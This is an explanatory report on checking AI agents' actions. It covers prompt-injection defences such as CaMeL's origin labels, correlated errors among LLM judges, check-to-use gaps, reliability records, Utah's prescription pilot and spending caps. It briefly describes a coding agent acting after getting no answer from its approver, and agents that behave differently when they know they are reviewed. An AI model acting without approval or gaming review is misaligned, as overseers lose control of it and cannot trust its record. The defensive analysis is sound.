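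*CapLite* (2026) points out that in the plain version of this approach, malicious text can still choose the details of a step in the fixed plan, such as the payee. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before each tool call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its "untrusted" label wherever the program uses it, and a policy can block anything from being sent there.

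*CapLite* is stricter and accepts only details that exactly match the user's request. In tests with small models, it completed about a quarter of harmless tasks. An accounts agent under that rule could pay only accounts whose numbers someone had typed into its instructions.

In the payment case, the agent took the new account number from the supplier's record, where somebody had entered it that morning. If the company treats its own records as trusted, the number counts as trusted once it is entered. Labels would help if the agent had taken the number from an email. To help here, the label would have to be kept when the number was entered, and this record doesn't even show where the request for the change came from.

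#### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with several agents working together. Adding CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test, it cut the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Most of that reduction came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

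Defences can reduce task completion far more when the task is unpredictable. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in which the agent learns what it has to do only as it works, for instance when a checkout page requires it to log in first. Three commercial models completed between 52 and 60 per cent of the tasks without any defence, but none with CaMeL. With DRIFT, a more flexible design that starts from a plan but can revise it, the same models completed between 30 and 37 per cent.

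The zero applies to a demanding kind of task. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of 97 that need replanning in the older test, on which many designs had done well, while all of their own tasks need it. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed a natural way to recover from a failed plan. *APPA* (2026) mentions a later system, Prudentia, that lets the agent ask a person for approval when it needs to use untrusted data.

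Setting up the policies takes work as well. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on Li and colleagues' tasks because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. The extra computing varies widely between designs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead (roughly, extra text for the model to process) of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style design and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, a related system that calls its planner again at every step. Stronger models may reduce some of these drawbacks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found that FIDES completed 68 per cent of a set of travel tasks with a model built for longer reasoning and 41 per cent with an ordinary one.

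Paying an approved invoice is fairly predictable. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and pays, always in that order, so a fixed plan would probably suit the task. It would suit a disputed invoice much less well, because the agent might have to follow a trail of credit notes and old emails that nobody could have planned for.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Automated checks can share their mistakes, just as two human approvers can. Take two checks that each miss 20 per cent of false payments. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same payments, both miss 20 per cent, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, when each check misses a share *q*:

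*share missed by both* = *q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. A correlation of 0.56 would raise the share that both miss from 4 to about 13 per cent.

That is a realistic figure for language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two written answers was better and compared their verdicts with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By one statistical measure, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

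Some of the shared errors may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, three judges that all answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake, and this matters more when real mistakes are rare. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors hardly affected the result for their ten smaller judges, but that check doesn't cover labels on which informed people would disagree. Judging written answers is also a different task from spotting fraud, so the correlation for payment checks could be higher or lower.

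Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among leading models from different developers as among three from Google. Leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller, less accurate ones. But a majority vote of a mixed group of eleven was right slightly less often than a majority vote of the three leading models, so more independent errors don't always make up for lower accuracy. Using a different kind of technology doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with automated judges of another type and found that they made errors in the same places.

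The evidence used in a check probably matters more than who or what does the checking. If someone has changed the account number in a supplier's record, a program and a manager will both approve a transfer to the new account if they only compare it with that record. A phone call to the supplier provides evidence that the person who changed the record may not control.

A company can measure how much two checks overlap in the errors they miss by giving both the same planted errors. If each check misses ten out of 50 false payments, and the checks are independent, about two payments should get past both. If eight get past both, the second check adds little, because it catches only two of the ten that the first one misses.

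### The gap between check and use

Information can change between a check and the action that relies on it. For example, a colleague might confirm the supplier's bank details at 23:50. If somebody edits the record again at 23:58 and the payment software looks up the account number at 23:59, the money goes to an account that nobody has checked, even though the colleague did her job properly.

Engineers call this gap *time of check to time of use*. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 realistic tasks for agents and judged that 56 could contain it, because a later step relied on something that might have changed since an earlier step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers devoted to the gap among the work it reviewed.

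One remedy is to shorten the gap between checking and acting. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of steps into single operations, so that the agent did no reasoning between them. In one set of tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But their three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence only from 12 to 8 per cent. In a separate test, the software meant to detect such sequences found at most a quarter of them. Combining steps also can't help when the check is a phone call.

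A more general remedy ties the approval to exactly what the approver saw. *Loop Engineering* (2026) does this for agents that write software. Each approval is a receipt that records the approver, the action, its target, the exact version of the code, the scope and the time of issue. Software accepts the receipt only once, and rejects it if the code has changed since the approval, even if the change looks trivial.

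A receipt for the payment would name the invoice, the amount, the account number and the current version of the supplier's record. Comparing that version with the record before paying would catch the edit. An expiry time alone would not, since an approval that lasts ten minutes from 23:50 is still valid at 23:58, but it helps with changes that the software can't see, such as a supplier closing the account without telling anyone.

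The comparison has to happen as the payment is sent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that an approval can become invalid while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, a trading agent may still have permission to place orders of up to USD 10,000 after someone has withdrawn an approval that a particular order depended on. Software that rechecks only the general limit will let that order through. For payments, the software can also simply put the confirmed account number directly into the transfer, so that it never looks the number up again.

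If the agent loses its connection and retries a request, one confirmation must not result in two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore gives each confirmation a fixed number of uses in a lasting record, and a retry draws on the same record.

Strict expiry also means asking people for approval more often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests lead to broad "remember my approval" settings, which recreate the stale approvals that expiry was supposed to prevent. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that an expiry time limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because the facts can change before the evidence expires.

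### Checking the EUR 48,000 payment

The accounts agent requests the transfer at 23:40. A fixed rule holds the payment because the account number is less than a day old. The rule requires no judgement and would work equally well if every model involved had been fooled. But it only establishes that the number is new, and most new numbers are genuine.

The software then checks for evidence about the account. The purchasing system confirms that the goods arrived, which shows that the company owes somebody EUR 48,000. The bank, if it offers the service, reports whether the account holder's name matches the supplier's. A mismatch would be a strong warning, while a match would be weaker evidence that the account belongs to the supplier, because a fraudster may have opened an account in a similar name.

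The best evidence comes from a colleague on call, who phones the supplier on a number the company held before the change. She asks the supplier to read out the account number, because a tired person might simply agree if she read it out herself. She types in what she hears, and the software compares it with the record. If the two match, she approves only this invoice, amount and account, and the approval expires at midnight. If they don't match, the payment stays on hold.

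If nobody answers, the payment also stays on hold, and the company loses its discount. A procedure that released the payment when the call failed would give a fraudster a reason to attempt the fraud late at night.

The call can also fail if an employee of the supplier is part of the fraud or the fraudster has taken over the old phone number. Either would require more than access to one supplier record. The call confirms only who owns the account, so a different check would have to establish that the goods were worth EUR 48,000.

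### What a rule can't test

Many companies pay an invoice only if it matches the order and the delivery note. Software can make this comparison perfectly and still approve payment for 400 office chairs ordered for a building the company is about to leave, because nothing in the documents shows that the purchase was a mistake.

Orban (2026) argues in *Civilizational Metamaterials* that an institution can prove that a process followed its rules, but that proving a decision was wise is a different task. He thinks the second task requires recorded reasons, adversarial review and accountability for outcomes. He builds on James C. Scott, a political scientist who criticised states for reducing complicated local life to whatever officials could measure. By the same argument, institutions that use agents may check the conditions a program can test and neglect the ones that matter. If a company demands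 two quotes for every purchase, buyers may collect a second quote that they never intend to accept. The software records that the purchase met the condition, and the manager stops asking whether it was needed.

Orban adds that good technical evidence can make matters worse when the institution behind it is corrupt or incompetent, because valid signatures give false assurance. He also describes credentials that are genuine but no longer apply, such as a signed confirmation of a research partnership that ended six months earlier.

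Salfeld-Nebgen accepts much of this. His hub would approve a prescription that met every condition even if the doctor or the agent had an illegitimate reason for it, and it has no way to test whether the policy itself is good. He replies that older institutions have the same weakness, and that human review of new or unusual cases can supplement the fixed conditions. The defence is reasonable for facts such as a licence or an account number. Dropping the account number check wouldn't make anybody think harder about chairs, and it would let more false payments through.

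The opposite danger is that checking takes so much work that the institution doesn't act at all. Orban imagines an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year, each needing about 40 hours of an analyst's time. With AI, consultants submit 2,000 that look equally good, and a full review would take 80,000 hours instead of 8,000. Analysts who can't check an application and don't dare approve it unread will leave it undecided. In Orban's model, this happens when the burden of checking outweighs the expected benefit of acting and, at the same time, acting without a check risks more than it is likely to gain.

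The payment case meets only the second condition. Paying without a check loses money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2 per cent, but a phone call costs far less than the discount it could preserve, so the company has no reason to halt the payment. The agency would need a comparable check, such as an inexpensive test that rejects the worst applications before an analyst opens them.

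Tests that take little effort could also address the complaint about crowding out, if they gave people more time for questions that software can't settle. Neither Orban, who proposes a trial in grant-review panels, nor Salfeld-Nebgen has shown that staff would use the time that way. A company could find out on a small scale by sampling 50 payments a year that passed every check and asking the departments concerned whether they would make the same purchase again.

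## A record of past performance in place of checking each action

Phoning the supplier is worthwhile for one EUR 48,000 payment, but hardly any company would do it for all 10,000 payments it makes in a year. Instead, a company can show that its agent handles a class of payments reliably, let those payments go ahead, and inspect a sample afterwards. Some wrong payments will get through, so the company needs to estimate how many and how much harm they could do.

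### Average success, consistency and severity

An agent's *average success rate* is the share of its attempts that end correctly. *Consistency* is the extent to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way, and *severity* is how much harm a failure does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and score consistency as follows:

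*consistency* = the average, over all tasks, of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them fail.

Suppose two agents each process ten kinds of invoice five times and get 40 of the 50 right, a success rate of 80 per cent. The steady agent always succeeds with eight kinds and always fails with the other two, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent fails once in five attempts with every kind, and its consistency is 0.36. The company can find the two kinds that the steady agent gets wrong in testing and give them to a clerk, but the erratic agent doesn't handle any kind reliably. A high consistency score isn't enough by itself, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

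The average error rate also doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. If two agents each make six mistakes in 600 payments, both have an error rate of 1 per cent. But one might have paid six EUR 20 invoices twice, while the other paid five such invoices twice and sent EUR 48,000 to a thief.

Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of a task's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent could still have a good average. Their scale still understates large differences in loss, since a severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, while a loss of EUR 48,000 is 2,400 times a loss of EUR 20. A company that can express its losses in euros should therefore do so.

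### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the accounts agent has made 600 payments without an error. If its true error rate were 0.5 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5 per cent, and a higher error rate would make the run even less likely. Statisticians call 0.5 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer for long runs:

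*upper bound* ≈ 3 ÷ *number of cases without an error*

| Payments without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 10,000 payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | About three weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly four months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Three years |

One error among the 600 payments would raise the bound to about 0.8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every payment has the same chance of going wrong and that outcomes don't affect each other. Real payments often break both assumptions. Paying the same rent into the same account every month provides little new evidence after the first few times. If 1 per cent of payments go to recently changed accounts, the record of 600 contains only about six. Even if all six were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for such payments would be 39 per cent, so the record barely helps in deciding about the EUR 48,000.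 The record also includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a supplier may take weeks to complain that its money never arrived.

Long tasks need much higher reliability at each step. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time completes all of them about 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). To complete the whole task 99 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

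This calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Up to 99 per cent of tasks could succeed if the failures all fell on the same few tasks, but only 80 per cent would if no two failures fell on the same task. The true figure may also be higher because the calculation ignores that agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

### How reliable current agents are

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is considerably shorter. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths. It has few tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail, so a handful of results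 can greatly change the longest estimates. Even an 80 per cent success rate would be far too low for unsupervised payments, and a horizon measured mostly on software tasks may not apply to invoices.

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability more directly. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

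Over those two years, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, which would concern an accounts department.

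The study tested one agent design on each set of tasks and used a language model to judge violations. The airline results cover only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The results support the claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate for a particular company's payments, which the company has to measure itself.

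### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent built by Doctronic renews prescriptions, and doctors review its work less as the pilot progresses. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

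TechTarget reports that the agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a 12-month pilot with three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, licensed reviewers examine every decision after it is made. Fortune (2026) instead describes a first stage of 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by review of 10 per cent of later interactions.

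If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs provide an average of little more than one case per drug. Counting 250 renewals in each category would produce a much better record. Still, 250 cases without a serious error would leave an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the rate of serious errors. Doctronic's co-founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors.

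ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that, in early results, the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9 per cent. Out of every 100 requests, then, the agent would have renewed six or seven that a doctor wasn't ready to approve.

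That isn't a rate of harmful errors, because a doctor may ask for a blood test and then renew the prescription anyway. Agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was right either, because the doctors relied on information the agent had gathered and could easily miss anything it had failed to ask. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record, which would provide a source of information other than the agent.

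The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state had begun an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase, so its results don't show what happens when renewals go out unreviewed. Some clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah objected that the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

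Utah's approach suits prescription renewals better than payments in one respect. A doctor who discovers a mistaken 90-day renewal within a week can still tell the patient to stop taking the drug, but money paid to a thief probably can't be recovered a week later.

### What a sample can find

Inspecting a random 10 per cent of payments is a good way to find a recurring fault. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times in a year, the sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. A single disastrous mistake has only a 10 per cent chance of being inspected, and by then the money will already have been paid.

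A company can therefore check every payment to a recently changed account before sending it, and check a sample of the rest afterwards. At ten minutes per check, the sample would take about 167 hours a year. Choosing the sample at random prevents staff or fraudsters from predicting which payments the company will check.

Inspecting only the payments the agent is unsure about would take less work, but it requires the agent's stated confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better at matching their average confidence to their average success. An agent that says it is 80 per cent sure of every payment, and gets 80 per cent right, matches the two perfectly, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the bad payments. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not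 on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Until a company has tested this ability on its own payments, it should also inspect a random sample of them.

### When the past is a poor guide

A record of past performance describes the agent that produced it, and that agent may change. Han reports a credit experiment where a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An institution can ask its provider for a fixed version of the model, but Han warns that this doesn't preserve the whole environment in which a hosted model runs. He wants institutions to renew an agent's authority whenever there is a material change in its model, in how its components are arranged or in the evidence the institution keeps.

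Frequent updates make it almost impossible to build a long record for any one version. If a provider released a new version every two months, a company that always adopted the newest one would make about 1,700 payments with each. Even if every payment were correct, the company could not show from live payments alone that a version's error rate was below about 0.18 per cent.

The company can shorten the wait by running stored invoices through a new release with the payment tool disconnected and comparing the results with the correct ones. If it has 30,000 old invoices, it can test the release on all of them before the release pays anybody. This is a good test of ordinary work, but it doesn't test how the release handles kinds of fraud that are absent from the old invoices.

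Conditions can change while the agent stays the same, for example when the company starts buying from another country. Smaller changes matter too. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models handled tool failures and altered data formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning of their instructions. A manager who edits the agent's instructions only for clarity may therefore need to repeat the tests.

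Fraudsters pose a harder problem because they look for cases the agent gets wrong. Six hundred honest invoices provide no evidence about how it handles a convincing false one. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study. A company can test its agent with planted frauds, but only using tricks its staff have thought of. A good record is therefore a weak reason to remove a fixed check on new account numbers.

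Human review can also make an agent's record look better than it is. If a clerk corrects ten wrong payments before they go out, the company's books show no errors, but that result reflects the clerk's work as well as the agent's. The company should record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, as Utah does by counting the renewals that doctors questioned. The agent might also behave differently if its instructions mention that a person will review its work. The company would remove that clue by using the same instructions whether or not someone will review the work, and by not telling the agent which payments will be checked.

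Releasing the agent in stages partly answers each objection. The company might let the agent pay invoices of up to EUR 500 without approval, compare its error rate with the rate under full review, and raise the limit only if the two are similar. The company should decide in advance how many errors will send the agent back to full review, because a manager who depends on the agent will be tempted to explain away its errors. A good record on small payments is still weak evidence of how the agent would handle a EUR 48,000 invoice, which is far more attractive to a thief.

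### How bank supervisors treat agents

Banks have long had to test the models they use, such as those that score loan applicants. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their guidance on this work, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It is mainly relevant to banks with more than USD 30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for not following it.

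The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of agents despite the exclusion, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. But there is now no specific US guidance on how long an agent's record should be before the bank can reduce its checks. American Banker concludes that bankers will have to sort out many of these questions themselves.

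One reasonable argument for leaving agents out is Han's point that the usual method of testing a model repeatedly to learn how it behaves doesn't work well when the model and its tools keep changing. But banks still need some method, and the exclusion depends on the kind of technology rather than on what the bank lets it do. To illustrate the difficulty, Certavixx Technologies' response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes one model in three roles: summarising research, recommending credit decisions to a person, and making payments. The possible harm is very different in each. Certavixx, a technology vendor, would base controls on a system's authority and require a new assessment whenever specified changes occur instead of at regular intervals.

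Certavixx was responding to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, lists 12 non-binding practices for financial institutions. It advises them to test and monitor each use of AI in proportion to its importance and risk, which allows a bank to inspect a sample of low-risk actions. Reuters reported that the draft suggested requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount.

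The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

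The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This limits what a company can infer from an agent's good record. If a clerk has paid domestic invoices correctly for a year, her manager can reasonably expect her to ask for help with her first foreign one. An agent with the same record may pay it without asking, so the company needs separate evidence for each kind of payment.

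If the company requires a person to approve payments above EUR 10,000, the EUR 48,000 payment will wait for approval however good the agent's record is. But a fraudster who knows the limit can send a false bank notice to collect a EUR 9,000 payment instead. Requiring approval whenever the account number is new would hold both payments.

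## Actions that cannot be checked in time

Holding a payment for approval works only if someone can respond before the delay does damage. The action may happen too fast for a person to step in, there may be too many actions for the available people to review, or the approver may be absent. These problems need different remedies, so a company that misidentifies the problem can spend money on one that doesn't help.

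### Speed, volume and absence

Adding staff does little to help when a program acts faster than people can check it. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a trader takes to read one. The company has to set limits in the software beforehand or slow the program down.

Even when each action could wait for review, there may be too many for people to check. If a shop's agent issued 40 refunds a minute and each review took a minute, the shop would need 40 reviewers working without a break. Sorting the refunds so that people review only some of them would require fewer reviewers. IMDA describes a graduated approach in which people monitor routine, low-risk tasks, handle exceptions and authorise only the more significant decisions.

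The EUR 48,000 payment is a single transfer that could probably be checked in a five-minute phone call, but the finance manager is asleep. The company needs a deputy who can decide, or a standing instruction for when nobody answers. An agent that gets no answer may go ahead anyway, as the coding agent in IMDA's discussion paper did. An approval rule should therefore specify what happens if no answer comes, and the software should enforce it.

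Many actions are urgent only because of how somebody set up the task. The discount in the payment case expires at midnight, but the company didn't have to wait until the last evening to pay. If the agent handled discounted invoices a day earlier, during office hours, an employee could phone the supplier. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, paying EUR 48,000 a day early costs about EUR 5. The shop's customers don't need their refunds within seconds either. The agent issues 40 a minute because the software allows it, or because a manager set a target for closing complaints quickly.

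Fraudsters also create urgency because a hurried employee is less likely to check, so a deadline in the same email as new bank details is a reason to slow down.

### Aircraft: following the machine at once

Some deadlines cannot be extended. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what followed.

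A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. The collision-avoidance systems then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The Boeing's crew had told Zurich about their descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

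The BFU also found long-standing causes. The rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company had long tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested. A second controller might have noticed the conflict while an ordinary instruction could still resolve it, so the second controller's absence probably helped create the emergency.

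The investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system whatever a controller tells them, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The current UK rule, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow the system, the controller is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre until normal control resumes. The pilot in command still has a duty to avert a collision under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*.

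A crew can defensibly obey an airborne collision avoidance system immediately because the system's role is so limited. According to the CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, it gives only vertical instructions, and two equipped aircraft coordinate theirs so that the manoeuvres complement each other. A crew that ignores its instruction loses its own protection and restricts what the other aircraft's system can do. ICAO specifies which alarms take precedence over these instructions, such as warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground. It also warns that pilots can misjudge what they see, particularly at night. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers a timely response from the crew the single most important factor in the system's performance.

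An accounts agent chooses among many kinds of action, and the other party to a payment may be trying to deceive it. More importantly, the agent can usually stop while somebody makes a phone call, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A payment can wait until morning at a cost of EUR 960. The aircraft precedent therefore doesn't justify obeying an agent merely because it is fast.

Institutions still need to decide beforehand how to settle conflicts. If the payment software holds a transfer and a sales director tells a junior clerk to release it, the clerk shouldn't have to work out at 23:50 whether the director can override the hold. The company could decide that only the finance manager may lift a hold, and only after somebody has confirmed the account.

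### Trading: limits before an order goes out

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than USD 460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. This happened during trading hours, when staff were at work, but by the time people understood what was happening, the program had already made most of the trades.

The US market-access rule already applied. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or looks erroneous. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, later found Knight's controls inadequate, and the firm paid USD 12 million to settle the case. The rule alone did not prevent the loss, so the case is evidence for limits that are actually in place between the program and the market.

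In a smaller case in Singapore, recounted by IMDA, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside price data. A trading firm's program then sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and a court refused to undo the trades. Software that stopped trading whenever the price data stopped arriving would have prevented this, even if nobody recognised the mistake in time.

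Trading limits are practical because software can calculate the amount at risk before each order and the broker controls how orders reach the market. Limits are similarly practical for payments, if they all pass through one piece of software, and for computing time. *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (Damle, 2025) recommends resource caps because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a six-figure cloud bill. But the harm from a misleading email to 5,000 customers is hard to estimate. A company can cap the number of emails an hour, though one email to the wrong journalist may do more harm than hundreds to customers.

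### Cars: changing who is responsible

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, sets out who is responsible when the person in the driver's seat can no longer be expected to monitor the driving. While an authorised car is driving itself, that person is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation must answer to the regulator for the car's driving. The person keeps other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over when the car properly signals them to.

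This is fairer than telling someone she may look away from the road and then blaming her for not braking. But it depends on conditions that ordinary business agents don't meet. Before the car goes on the road, the government must authorise it against a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, and an identified company must accept responsibility for it. No comparable authorisation exists for an accounts agent. If its deployer announced that the finance manager was no longer responsible for payments at night, nobody would have taken over her duty.

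The Act also requires that a request to take over give the person enough time to respond. An agent that messages the finance manager at 23:58, two minutes before the discount expires, has technically asked for approval, but she does not have time to wake up, read the message, find the supplier's old phone number and reach somebody. The payment software should treat silence after such a message as neither approval nor refusal.

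### What an agent can do without an answer

An agent that can't get a check in time has more choices than acting or giving up.

| Response | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A payment to a company under sanctions | If the refusal was a mistake, somebody has to start again |
| Hold | A transfer to an unconfirmed account | Held work piles up if nobody is responsible for it |
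| Take a reversible step first | Closing a customer's account by suspending it before deleting anything | The reversal fails because nobody ever tested it |
| Act within a cap | Small refunds up to a nightly total | Errors below the cap still go through |
| Act and review | Password resets | The review comes after the last chance to undo the action |

The responses can be combined. If a bank's agent detects unusual card payments at three in the morning, it can freeze the card at once and leave the decision to cancel it until a person has spoken to the customer. The freeze may still leave an honest traveller unable to pay for a hotel, but the bank can lift it within minutes.

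A company also needs to know that it can reverse the action. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of recovery in only 2 of the 63 public documents they examined. A customer choosing a product should therefore ask to see recovery demonstrated.

### How much a cap saves

A cap limits the damage done before anyone notices a fault. The most the institution can lose in that time is:

*exposure* = *actions per minute* × *value of each action* × *minutes until somebody stops them*

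Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent refund people who aren't owed anything. If the agent issues 40 refunds a minute at EUR 60 each and somebody stops it after 15 minutes, the shop could lose EUR 36,000. If the software allows only five refunds a minute, the shop could lose EUR 4,500 in the same time. These figures assume that every refund is wrong. If one in ten is wrong, the losses are a tenth as large.

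Quicker detection can reduce the exposure almost as much. At the original speed, an alarm that stops the agent after two minutes limits it to EUR 4,800. But the alarm has to detect the fault, whereas the cap works even if every refund looks normal.

The cap delays legitimate refunds when many are due at once. If a concert is cancelled and 600 customers become entitled to refunds, the agent could pay them all in 15 minutes without a cap. At five a minute, the last customer waits two hours. That seems a small inconvenience for a refund, but the same delay would be unacceptable for an agent that sends flood warnings.

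A limit per minute isn't enough when nobody is watching. If the fault begins at midnight and the first employee arrives at eight, five refunds of EUR 60 a minute add up to EUR 144,000. The shop therefore also needs a total limit, such as EUR 10,000 a night, after which the agent stops until a person restarts it. At that rate, the agent would reach the limit in about 33 minutes. The software should count euros as well as refunds, because five refunds of EUR 600 would expose the shop to ten times the loss.

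### A database deleted in nine seconds

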